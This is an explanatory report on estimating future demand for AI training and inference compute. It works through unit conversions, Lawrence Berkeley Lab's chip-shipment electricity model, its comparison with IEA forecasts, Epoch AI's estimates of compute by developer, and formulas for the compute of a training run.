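# Estimating future demand for AI training and inference compute

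## What is being forecast, and in which units

Compute is the computing work that AI systems do and, by extension, the chips and electricity behind it. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Accelerators, chips specialised for AI such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, perform quadrillions of these operations a second. Governments, utilities, research institutes and market analysts all publish estimates of how much compute AI will need in five or ten years, and these estimates differ several-fold. Some of the difference reflects real disagreement about the future, but a good deal of it arises because forecasters measure different things, such as the operations used to train a single model, the electricity a country's data centres use in a year, or the power that developers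 have asked a grid operator to reserve.

### Training, experiments and inference

A developer trains a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters. The compute used to produce one model is its training compute, measured in total FLOP. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. It is usually measured in tokens, the units of text a language model reads or writes, which are on average a little shorter than a word. Developers also use a great deal of compute that outsiders rarely see, on trial runs, synthetic data and models they never release. R&D compute covers all of a developer's training runs and experiments, but not serving users.

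The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs for its released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Someone who knows only what a developer's final runs cost would therefore have to multiply by something between four and ten to estimate its R&D compute spending, and three companies are not much evidence for choosing the multiplier. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

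Demand for inference depends on how many people and programs use the models and how much text each request involves, whereas the size of a training run depends on what the developer can pay for and expects to gain. Training and inference also differ in utilisation, which is how hard running equipment works. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's national estimate, assumes that AI servers in 2030 will run at 80% of their maximum in training and 20% in inference. An idle server still draws power (20% of its rated maximum, the report assumes), so shifting servers from training to inference cuts the operations they perform by much more than the electricity they use.

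### Who needs a forecast, and how far ahead

A utility wants to know the peak power demand at a specific location years in advance, because substations and transmission lines take years to build. A ministry usually wants a national total five or ten years ahead. Companies that buy accelerators forecast a few quarters ahead, in units and dollars. People who forecast AI progress care mostly about training and R&D compute at the leading developers, which Epoch AI treats as crucial to improving AI capabilities.

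Hard evidence for forecasts covers only the next few years. Smith and colleagues note that chip forecasts become especially uncertain beyond the period covered by product orders, which is six months to two years. Construction sites provide evidence slightly further ahead, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its satellite survey of AI data centres limits most of the coverage to the next two or three years. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a talk on the laboratory's previous estimate, said that forecasts for three to four years can rest on chip orders and buildings under construction, and that longer ones are much more speculative, "especially when considering local demands". A utility's ten-year forecast for a single district is therefore especially speculative.

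The evidence changes so fast that the date of a forecast matters as much as its target year. Some forecasters reissue their estimates regularly, and each dated edition is called a vintage. A fair comparison between two forecasters uses vintages from about the same month.

### Served and unconstrained demand

Unconstrained demand is the compute that people would use at a stated price if supply had no limit. Served demand is the compute they actually use, which cannot exceed what suppliers have built. Write D(p) for the compute that users would buy at price p, and K for the compute that exists. Then served demand is

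S = min(D(p), K).

When demand D(p) exceeds capacity K, recorded use S equals K, and changes in demand don't affect it unless demand falls below K. A growth curve fitted to use in such periods therefore tracks chip production rather than demand.

Analysts at IDC, the market-research firm whose shipment data Smith and colleagues use, told them that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside each chip, currently limits the market. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and adds that demand still exceeds supply. That growth rate is good evidence of how fast manufacturers can expand, but very weak evidence of how fast users' demand is growing.

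Without the price p in the formula, "demand" has no definite meaning, since almost any amount of compute would be used if it were free. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates token demand "at current prices" at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. It estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its main 2025 generation, could deliver 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second if all of them served one large open model. The ranges overlap, so the levels alone do not establish a shortage. The growth rates are more informative, since demand appears to grow about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand that began at a tenth of capacity would catch up in a little over two years. The tenfold figure is the weakest part of this comparison. It comes from counts of all tokens, including those from small cheap models, over a period when prices changed a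 great deal, so it does not measure how D(p) grew at a fixed p.

Sellers who run short either raise prices or ration. Anthropic, for instance, has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. A utility can reasonably plan on served demand, since chips that nobody has made draw no power. An investor who is deciding whether to pay for another chip factory needs the unconstrained figure, with its price. (Electrical engineers add a further meaning: for them "demand" is simply the power a customer draws at a given moment.)

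### Units and conversions

FLOP is the unit that best fits the work itself. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. To add up chips of different makes, they convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same total computing speed. The H100 was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second. Nvidia's data sheets list double that figure because they count operations that the chip can skip when many of the numbers are zero, which doesn't help most workloads. Chip names also cause twofold errors. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, but industry sources who report 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

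Counts of H100e also need a date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100e, growing 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at around 20 million. At that growth rate, capacity would rise from the first figure to the second in less than two months. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier lab together used about 5.5 million at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs things like advertising and recommendation systems, so a forecast of "AI compute" that covers only chatbots will be much lower than one that covers every accelerator.

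The H100e is a weak measure of inference capacity. To write each token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of that transfer often limits it more than its arithmetic speed does. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold.

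A figure in gigawatts may refer to IT load, total facility power or interconnection capacity, which people routinely confuse. IT load is the power that computing equipment draws, or the power available to it. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of total facility power to IT load is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Strictly, PUE compares energy use over a year, and the ratio at full load on a hot day (the "peak PUE") is somewhat higher. Interconnection capacity is the maximum power a site has requested or contracted from the grid. Terawatt-hours measure energy, and converting between gigawatts and terawatt-hours requires a load factor, which is average power divided by peak or contracted power. Power demand comes from the installed base, meaning all the chips or servers in operation at a given time, which lags behind sales. Epoch AI estimates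 that only about 69% of the AI computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025 was operating.

| From | To | Calculation | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | H100e | chips × 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | paper speed stands for real speed |
| Chips | IT load | chips × server watts per chip × 1.14 | network and other equipment adds 14% |
| IT load | facility power | IT load × 1.2 to 1.4 | peak PUE |
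| Facility power | TWh a year | GW × load factor × 8.76 | average draw over the year |
| Average draw | interconnection capacity | GW ÷ 0.5 | sites use about half their connection |
| FLOP/s | FLOP a year | FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ × achieved share | chips reach 15–35% of peak in pre-training |
| IT load | capital cost | GW × $38 billion | cost per watt stays flat across chip types |
| Yearly rental bill | H100e | dollars ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760) | the rental price |

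Dollars are the least stable unit here, because converting them to compute requires a price that few people outside the deal know. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales uses Nvidia's reported revenue to estimate about $126 billion for the same generation and closer to $30,000 per GPU. Rental prices create the same problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would rent 2.3 million H100e at $1.95 an hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, or 3.4 million at $1.34, its estimate of what Meta paid in late 2025.

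It helps to compare conversions from power and from spending. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated 1.74 million H100e from the company's disclosed 1.9 GW and 1.64 million from its reported cloud spending. A year earlier, the estimates were 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, a gap of about a third. OpenAI did not specify whether the power it disclosed was IT load or facility power. If it was facility power, the 1.74 million estimate falls to just over 1 million.

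### A site with 1 GW of IT load

Suppose a site with 1 GW of IT load is filled with B200 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 racks. Each GPU accounts for 1,833 watts at the server, and adding the 14% for other equipment brings that to about 2,090 watts. One gigawatt then supports about 479,000 GPUs. At 2.53 H100e each, they total 1.21 million H100e, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Running at peak speed for a year, they would perform 7.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

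No real workload reaches the peak. At the 15–35% that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, the year's output is between 1.1 and 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶, so the site could do that much work in one to two weeks. (For a run in 16-bit arithmetic, the peak speed halves and the time doubles.)

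Assuming a peak PUE of 1.3, the facility's power capacity is 1.3 GW. At a load factor of 70%, here meaning average facility draw over facility capacity, it draws 0.91 GW on average and consumes about 8 TWh a year. If data centres use about half of their interconnection capacity, as Smith and colleagues estimate, the developer would request 1.8 GW from the grid. Building the site would cost roughly $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

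| Assumption changed | GPUs or other chips | H100e | Peak FLOP a year | TWh a year | Interconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GB200 racks, PUE 1.3, load factor 70%) | 479,000 | 1.21 million | 7.6 × 10²⁸ | 8.0 | 1.8 GW |
| H100 chips | 688,000 | 0.69 million | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | 8.0 | 1.8 GW |
| Amazon Trainium2 chips | 1,150,000 | 0.75 million | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 8.0 | 1.8 GW |
| PUE 1.2 | 479,000 | 1.21 million | 7.6 × 10²⁸ | 7.4 | 1.7 GW |
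| PUE 1.4 | 479,000 | 1.21 million | 7.6 × 10²⁸ | 8.6 | 2.0 GW |
| Load factor 60% | 479,000 | 1.21 million | 7.6 × 10²⁸ | 6.8 | 1.8 GW |
| Load factor 80% | 479,000 | 1.21 million | 7.6 × 10²⁸ | 9.1 | 1.8 GW |
| The 1 GW is facility power | 368,000 | 0.93 million | 5.8 × 10²⁸ | 6.1 | 1.4 GW |

The choice of chip changes the compute by a factor of nearly 1.8 without changing the electricity, whereas PUE and load factor change only the electricity. Forecasts in FLOP and gigawatts can therefore both be right and still grow at very different rates. For example, ten times the compute takes only about 5.7 times the power if the old chips are H100s and the new ones are GB200s.

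Actual sites match the numbers fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100e, while Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which uses Trainium2, has more power (1,037 MW) but fewer H100e (818,000).

The interconnection column is the least certain. The 50% is a rough average for data centres of every kind and reflects spare capacity for redundancy and maintenance. A developer with less margin might ask for little more than the 1.3 GW the facility can draw. Dividing by a fixed 50% can also overstate the requirement. Smith and colleagues' central case for all US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh, which is an average draw of 74 GW and, at 50%, an interconnection capacity of 148 GW. In their scenario where inference servers are used more heavily, consumption rises to 782 TWh. Dividing by 50% again would give 179 GW, but the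 equipment is the same, so the requirement stays at 148 GW. The load-factor rows above leave interconnection at 1.8 GW for the same reason.

### Five methods and the inputs they share

Chip-shipment models estimate how many accelerators are in use from manufacturers' sales and an assumed service life, then multiply by power per chip. Extrapolations of training runs fit a growth rate to the FLOP used to train the largest models and project it forward. Inference models multiply users by requests per user, tokens per request and compute per token. Surveys collect researchers' and companies' estimates of how much compute they will need. Utility and grid projections add up the connections that developers have requested, discount those unlikely to go ahead, and apply a load factor.

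These lines of evidence are not fully separate, because they rely on similar conversions. Any method that ends in gigawatts needs power per chip, an overhead for the rest of the equipment, and a PUE. Epoch AI converts GPU power to whole-facility power by multiplying three factors, 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44, using Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 and two published figures for PUE. The 1.14 comes from one Nvidia reference design, and Epoch applies it to every chip type in its survey of data centres. Epoch's 90% range for that factor is 1.00 to 1.35. Going from the low end to the high end, with the other factors held fixed, reduces the GPU count at the 1 GW site from 546,000 to 404,000. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, also has to assume server overhead, data-centre overhead and utilisation to forecast the power needs of frontier training.

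Data sources also overlap. Epoch AI often infers the chips in a building from its estimates of who owns which chips, and it uses overheads from its building survey to estimate developers' compute, so agreement among these datasets is weaker confirmation than it looks. If n estimates share an error with variance σ_c², and each also has an independent error with variance σ_e², the error in their average has variance σ_c² + σ_e²/n, so adding estimates shrinks only the second term.

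## Forecasting from chip shipments

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates national data-centre electricity use with a chip-shipment model, which it updated in June 2026. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and forecast 649 TWh, or 11.8%, for 2030. Both figures exclude cryptocurrency mining.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

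The model starts with accelerator shipments, which were just over 7 million in 2024 and are forecast to reach 19 million in 2030. Because accelerators draw power as part of a server, Smith and colleagues sort the GPUs into servers that hold two, four or eight of them. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs counts as 18 four-GPU servers. Servers with custom chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, hold five or six each. This gives a little over 1.5 million accelerator servers shipped in 2024 and a forecast of 4.4 million for 2030.

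The next step is the installed base. If every server lasts L years, then

B_t = B_(t−1) + N_t − N_(t−L),

where B_t is the number of servers running in year t and N_t the number shipped that year. Smith and colleagues set L at five years for servers with accelerators and 5.7 years for the others. Their stock of AI servers grows from 4.2 million in 2024 to nearly 19 million in 2030. With a five-year life, all 19 million ship between 2026 and 2030, but the shipment data stop in autumn 2025. Every AI server in the 2030 estimate is therefore itself a forecast, and product orders vouch for at most the first two years of them.

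Each server's average power depends on how much of the time it works:

P = R × [u × a + (1 − u) × d].

Here R is the server's rated power, the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Utilisation is u, a is the share of rated power the server draws when fully at work, and d is the share it draws when idle. If a is 80%, chosen for illustration, and d is 20%, a training server with u at 80% averages 68% of its rated power. An inference server with u at 20% averages 32%, half of which it draws while idle.

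Multiplying the number of servers by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the electricity that the IT equipment uses, and multiplying that by PUE gives the total. A rough calculation supports the 2030 figure. The most common AI servers average a little over 2 kW, and 19 million servers at 2.1 kW draw 40 GW, or about 350 TWh a year. The published shares imply almost the same number.

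| Part of the 2030 reference case | TWh |
|---|---|
| AI servers | 357 |
| Other servers | 68 |
| Storage and networking | 52 |
| Cooling and power losses | 172 |
| Total | 649 |

The cooling figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Smith and colleagues give a PUE of about 1.14 for facilities serving AI equipment in 2030 and 1.36 for all data centres together. Since AI servers use 55% of the electricity, both numbers can be right only if everything else has a PUE of about 2, far worse than the national average of 1.55 in 2018. Perhaps many AI servers are in ordinary, less efficient buildings. If not, the 649 TWh estimate is probably 60 to 80 TWh too high.

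The published formula also has a smaller bias because it counts a server shipped in December as if it had run all year. Averaging the stock at the start and end of 2030 would lower the estimate of AI servers' electricity use by less than 8%.

### What moves the 2030 figure

Smith and colleagues vary one or two inputs at a time, then shift all the inputs in the same direction to get the outer range of 521 to 843 TWh.

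| Case | Change from the reference case | 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | 649 | |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 | −10.8% |
| Shorter life | AI servers last four years | 590 | −9.1% |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom chips | 664 | +2.4% |
| Higher inference power | idle power 30% of rated power, inference utilisation 30% | 782 | +20.6% |
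| Everything low | all low values, training utilisation 75% | 521 | −19.6% |
| Everything high | all high values, training utilisation 85%, 5.5-year life | 843 | +29.9% |

Cutting shipments by 15% lowers the total by about 11%, because AI servers and their share of the cooling make up about three quarters of the total, while conventional servers and storage stay the same.

The shorter life removes the 2026 shipments, about 3 million servers, from the 2030 stock. Evidence on real lifetimes conflicts. Smith and colleagues cite an unnamed Google architect who expects data-centre GPUs to last one to three years, and also Google's statement that eight-year-old TPUs are still fully used. They hold shipments constant in this case because they assume buyers already allow for how long chips last. The result depends on that assumption, because if buyers instead replaced each failed chip at once, shipments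 would rise and electricity use would barely change.

Inference power has the largest effect. Smith and colleagues attribute 20% of AI server power in 2030 to training and 80% to inference. With utilisation of 80% for training and 20% for inference, average utilisation is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. If active servers still draw 80% of their rated power (a = 80%) and idle servers draw 20%, the average AI server draws 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2, or 39% of its rated power. In the higher-inference case, utilisation is 40% and idle power is 30%, so the average rises to 50%. This 28% increase matches the one Smith and colleagues report, and it hardly depends on the value chosen for a.

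Inference power has the largest effect partly because Smith and colleagues vary it more. They raise idle power and inference utilisation by half each, but change shipments by only 15%. Per percentage point of change, shipments have a larger effect. The wider range is still reasonable, because there is the least evidence about inference power. The laboratory's previous edition, published in December 2024, assumed 40% utilisation for inference. Industry experts have since said that the true figure is much lower, because operators must install enough servers for the busiest hours and many stand idle the rest of the time. Nobody has published measurements that would settle the question.

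Idle power is just as uncertain. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support the 20% figure, and a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer confirmed it. Other experts suspected that operators who want fast responses keep idle servers in a higher-power state, and that idle power in AI data centres could reach 50% of rated power. Using 50% in the formula, with utilisation unchanged, raises the 2030 total to roughly 900 TWh, above the published range.

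Smith and colleagues call the range of 521 to 843 TWh a stress test, and it should not be read as a probability interval. Even the highest case keeps GPU shipments at the level analysts forecast in late 2025, so the range does not account for higher sales. It also leaves out uncertainty about PUE and power at full load, which the previous edition included.

### Converting to grid capacity

At 50% average utilization, the reference case's average draw of 74 GW requires 148 GW of interconnection capacity. The same calculation gives 44 GW for 2024, so the country would have to add about 17.4 GW a year.

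The chip model's result depends as much on the 50% utilization figure as on any other input, and Smith and colleagues say this figure is not well documented. The requirement would be 185 GW at 40% and 124 GW at 60%. The industry is trying to raise utilization, and some developers plan to generate their own power and may never ask for a grid connection. In the higher-inference case, the same equipment would use 60% of the 148 GW, so a utility that sized its network from the energy forecast alone would build too much.

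### Where the shipment data come from, and how they fail

Chip companies don't publish how many accelerators they sell to each customer, so Smith and colleagues rely on estimates from two market-research firms. IDC supplies the shipment forecasts, and Omdia supplies estimates of which servers the chips go into, along with its own count of global shipments. Both firms sell their data, so a reader without a subscription cannot rerun the model.

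Analysts at these firms combine server makers' production plans, foundries' supply and investment figures, and output of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. They often estimate revenue first and then divide by an average price:

units = revenue ÷ average selling price.

Any error in the assumed price causes an error in the estimated number of chips. For Nvidia's Hopper generation, the number of chips per billion dollars differs by about a sixth depending on whether the estimate uses Jensen Huang's average price or Epoch AI's. The price of a product that doesn't exist yet is much harder to predict, and so is the mix of products that customers will choose.

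Unit forecasts have changed sharply between releases of the same dataset. Berkeley Lab has obtained four releases of IDC's semiconductor data since autumn 2023. In the later releases, IDC cut its forecast of accelerator units for 2030 by as much as half, but it raised its revenue forecast substantially between mid-2025 and December 2025. Analysts had come to expect fewer, larger and more expensive chips.

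These two revisions are less contradictory than they look, because a "GPU" is not a fixed quantity. IDC's analysts told Smith and colleagues that they forecast high-end GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of the silicon dies inside. Die supply limits the market, so the analysts expect total die production to match the forecast even if each future GPU contains more dies. Power rises with die area, so a forecaster can halve the number of chips without halving the electricity if the rated power per chip rises to match. Multiplying the new unit count by an old chip's power would greatly underestimate electricity demand.

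This makes the 15% cut in the "fewer chips" case look small. Smith and colleagues chose it partly to allow for further downward revisions, but the revisions they had just seen were up to three times as large. Part of those revisions came from the changing unit, but nobody can say how much. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that "frequent changes and uncertainties remain".

Custom chips are hard to count. They made up 27% of accelerator shipments in 2024, and most were Google's TPUs and Meta's MTIA chips. Manufacturers report revenue from custom chips as a lump sum, and the companies that design them seldom disclose how many they install. Omdia forecasts many more of these chips than IDC does, but its forecast may include some that are unrelated to AI.

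IDC also uses its global total for custom chips as its US figure, and Smith and colleagues keep that assumption because they have nothing better. The figure is certainly too high, since Google rents out TPUs in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. In the sensitivity table, adding 15% to custom chips adds 15 TWh, so custom chips account for about 100 TWh in 2030. If a fifth of them were abroad, the US estimate would fall by about 20 TWh.

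### Two editions of the same model

The December 2024 edition gave only a range for 2028, 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity. The new reference case for 2028 is 464 TWh, in the middle of that range. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because almost every important input changed in the eighteen months between the editions.

| Input | December 2024 edition | June 2026 edition | Effect on the estimate |
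|---|---|---|---|
| GPU shipments | higher | lower for 2023 and 2024 and for later years | down |
| Custom AI chips | not included | included | up |
| Chips behind the power figures | up to the H100 | Blackwell and other recent chips | up |
| Inference utilisation | 40% | rising to 20% by 2030 | down |
| Life of AI servers | up to 5.7 years | 5 years | down |
| All servers shipped in 2028 | | 20% more than before | up |

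The change in inference utilisation alone lowers an inference server's average power by about a quarter (from 44% of rated power to 32%, with a at 80%). More powerful chips and the newly counted custom ones offset this reduction. The steady total is weak evidence that the model is right, because the errors happened to cancel out. Two modellers who each corrected only half of these inputs could easily have ended up 100 TWh apart.

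The estimates for past years also changed, so a shipment model's figure is not firm even for the previous year. The new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the previous edition's range for that year, mainly because the research firms reduced their counts of GPUs that had already shipped.

### Why the International Energy Agency's figure is lower

In early 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that US data centres would use about 430 TWh of electricity in 2030. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, but their central case is 649 TWh, about 50% higher, and their lowest case is also above the IEA figure. EPRI's 2026 scenarios range from roughly 390 to 800 TWh, which includes both the IEA figure and this central case. Lowering the central case to 430 TWh through shipments alone would mean removing about 46% of its AI chip shipments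 between 2026 and 2030.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments, but the dates of the two forecasts must account for some of it. Their data run to late 2025, after another year of rising orders, and they count custom chips, treating all of them as American. If the dates explained everything, the IEA's later editions should have moved up towards the Berkeley figure, but they have moved very little. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put world consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, close to the agency's projection a year earlier. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the World Energy Outlook of November 2026 raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh, which Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes to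 the Stated Policies Scenario.

The US and world forecasts fit together badly. Berkeley Lab's reference case puts US consumption at about 234 TWh in 2025, which leaves 251 TWh for the rest of the world. In 2030 it leaves 351 of the world's 1,000 TWh. Consumption outside the United States would then grow by only 7% a year, after growing by about 13% in 2025. That seems too slow, since the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports planned projects of almost 10 GW in the Middle East and a pipeline in the European Union equal to 2.3 times its current installed capacity. If the rest of the world kept growing at 13% a year, the world total in 2030 would be about 1,100 TWh. At least one of the two forecasts is probably off by roughly 100 TWh.

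The IEA says it held its projection steady because bottlenecks have tightened. High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the IEA found that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new memory factory takes about two years to start production. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a grid connection can take five to ten. The IEA concludes that fast growth before 2030 has become less likely despite booming investment, and sees the potential for faster growth after 2030.

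How much this should lower the Berkeley estimate depends on the bottleneck. A memory shortage reduces the number of accelerators that manufacturers can ship, and analysts who track memory output should already have included it in their forecasts. A shortage of grid connections instead delays the use of chips that have already shipped. Smith and colleagues do not model the availability of power, and they count delivered servers as running. But buyers will not keep buying chips they cannot plug in, as Epoch AI points out, so a long-lasting power shortage would eventually reduce shipments. If the 649 TWh is too high for this reason, most of the error is in the market forecast for 2028 to 2030, years for which nobody has placed orders.

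Correcting the problems with PUE and with custom chips abroad might also lower the Berkeley figure by 80 to 100 TWh, to around 550 TWh. That would fit the IEA's world total much better but would still be well above 430 TWh. The later Berkeley estimate is the better starting point for the United States because the IEA's early-2025 figure uses data from before most of the current orders. Revisions to the shipment assumptions are more likely to lower the Berkeley estimate than raise it, while revisions to the inference power assumptions are more likely to raise it.

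### Who uses the chips

Electricity models don't identify which companies use the chips. To find out, Epoch AI also starts from manufacturers' sales, but it counts computing power rather than electricity use.

Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and chips take τ years to install, the share in operation is g^(−τ). The stock tripled in 2025, so about 75% of the chips would be running with a three-month delay and a little under 60% with a six-month delay. Epoch AI therefore estimates that about 16 million H100e were running under the shorter delay and 12 million under the longer one. Applying a single average delay to all chips can give the wrong share. If a third of the chips were installed immediately and the rest took a year, 56% of a stock that triples annually would be running, compared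 with 33% if every chip took a year.

The evidence used to assign operating chips to developers differs by developer. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity and uses mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales over the same period, shifted by half a quarter to two quarters.

The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Anthropic uses a mixture of Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the Trainium2 chips deliver about a quarter less compute per megawatt than the others. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 accounts for about half of the power, which gives 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million. Varying that share from 20% to 80% changes the estimate by only 15%. The power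 figure is a larger source of uncertainty. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power in the memo was about 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. OpenAI also had an interest in how investors saw its rival's size.

Google and Meta own their chips and use many of them for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. For them Epoch AI has to estimate the share that goes to the frontier laboratory. Google had about 3.42 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Its finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that Google DeepMind's models take 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, so

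3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) = 1.58 million H100e.

The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesswork, as Epoch AI admits. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's compute. Adding DeepMind's services to users would leave little compute for Google's other uses. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest company to estimate because nearly all its chips are in two Memphis data centres that its parent company has described in public filings.

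| Developer | Main evidence for 2025 | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | its own power disclosure | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guessed share | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | a rival's memo on its power | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
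| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and a guessed share | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | two known data centres | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The five central estimates for the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of an operating stock of 16 million. The longer installation delay would shrink the operating stock and bring the share closer to half, though it would shrink the Google and Meta figures too. OpenAI alone had between 10% and 15% of the stock. The remaining chips ran advertising and recommendation systems, cloud customers' own models, open-weight language models, image and video generators, and many other workloads.

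A forecast of the leading laboratories' compute based on chip shipments also depends on their share of the world's total. The five developers' combined compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Their share therefore rose, and it cannot keep rising at that rate for long. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share after t years is 0.2 × (4/3)^t, which reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in just under five.

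After that, the leading laboratories' compute could grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from what Epoch AI estimates could be $1 trillion in 2027.

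## Extrapolating the compute of the largest training runs

Chip sales determine how much compute exists, but not how much of it goes into any one model. Forecasters estimate that share by extrapolating from the largest past training runs. They have done so since at least 2018, so their early extrapolations can be compared with the training runs that followed.

### Estimating one run from outside

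Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give two formulas for a run's compute, which they explain at length in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One counts the operations directly:

FLOP = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data.

Training a neural network takes about 2 × 3 × connections × training examples FLOP. The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per connection. The factor of 3 arises because adjusting the parameters after each example takes about twice as much work as producing the output. In a language model, the number of connections is roughly the number of parameters, and the examples are tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training run took about 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. For models that activate only some of their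 parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so using the larger number would overstate its training compute 18-fold.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Take Grok 3, which SpaceXAI released in February 2025 after training it on about 100,000 H100s for perhaps 120 days. An H100 peaks at 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training, so the cluster could have performed at most 1.03 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for memory and for one another. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models, while Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. That puts Grok 3 somewhere between 3.1 and 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.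 EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI's researchers prepared, has roughly 4 × 10²⁶. (These percentages are shares of the 16-bit peak. The 15–35% used above for the 1 GW site is a share of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.)

Both formulas require information that developers have mostly stopped publishing. OpenAI said only that GPT-4.5 was a "new order of magnitude of compute". EPRI takes this to mean roughly as much training compute as Grok 3, but notes that a tenfold increase on GPT-4 would be only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many estimates for recent models depend on similar guesses about how much hardware a company used and for how long.

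### Fitting a growth rate

If compute grows by a constant factor g each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line:

log C(t) = a + t × log g.

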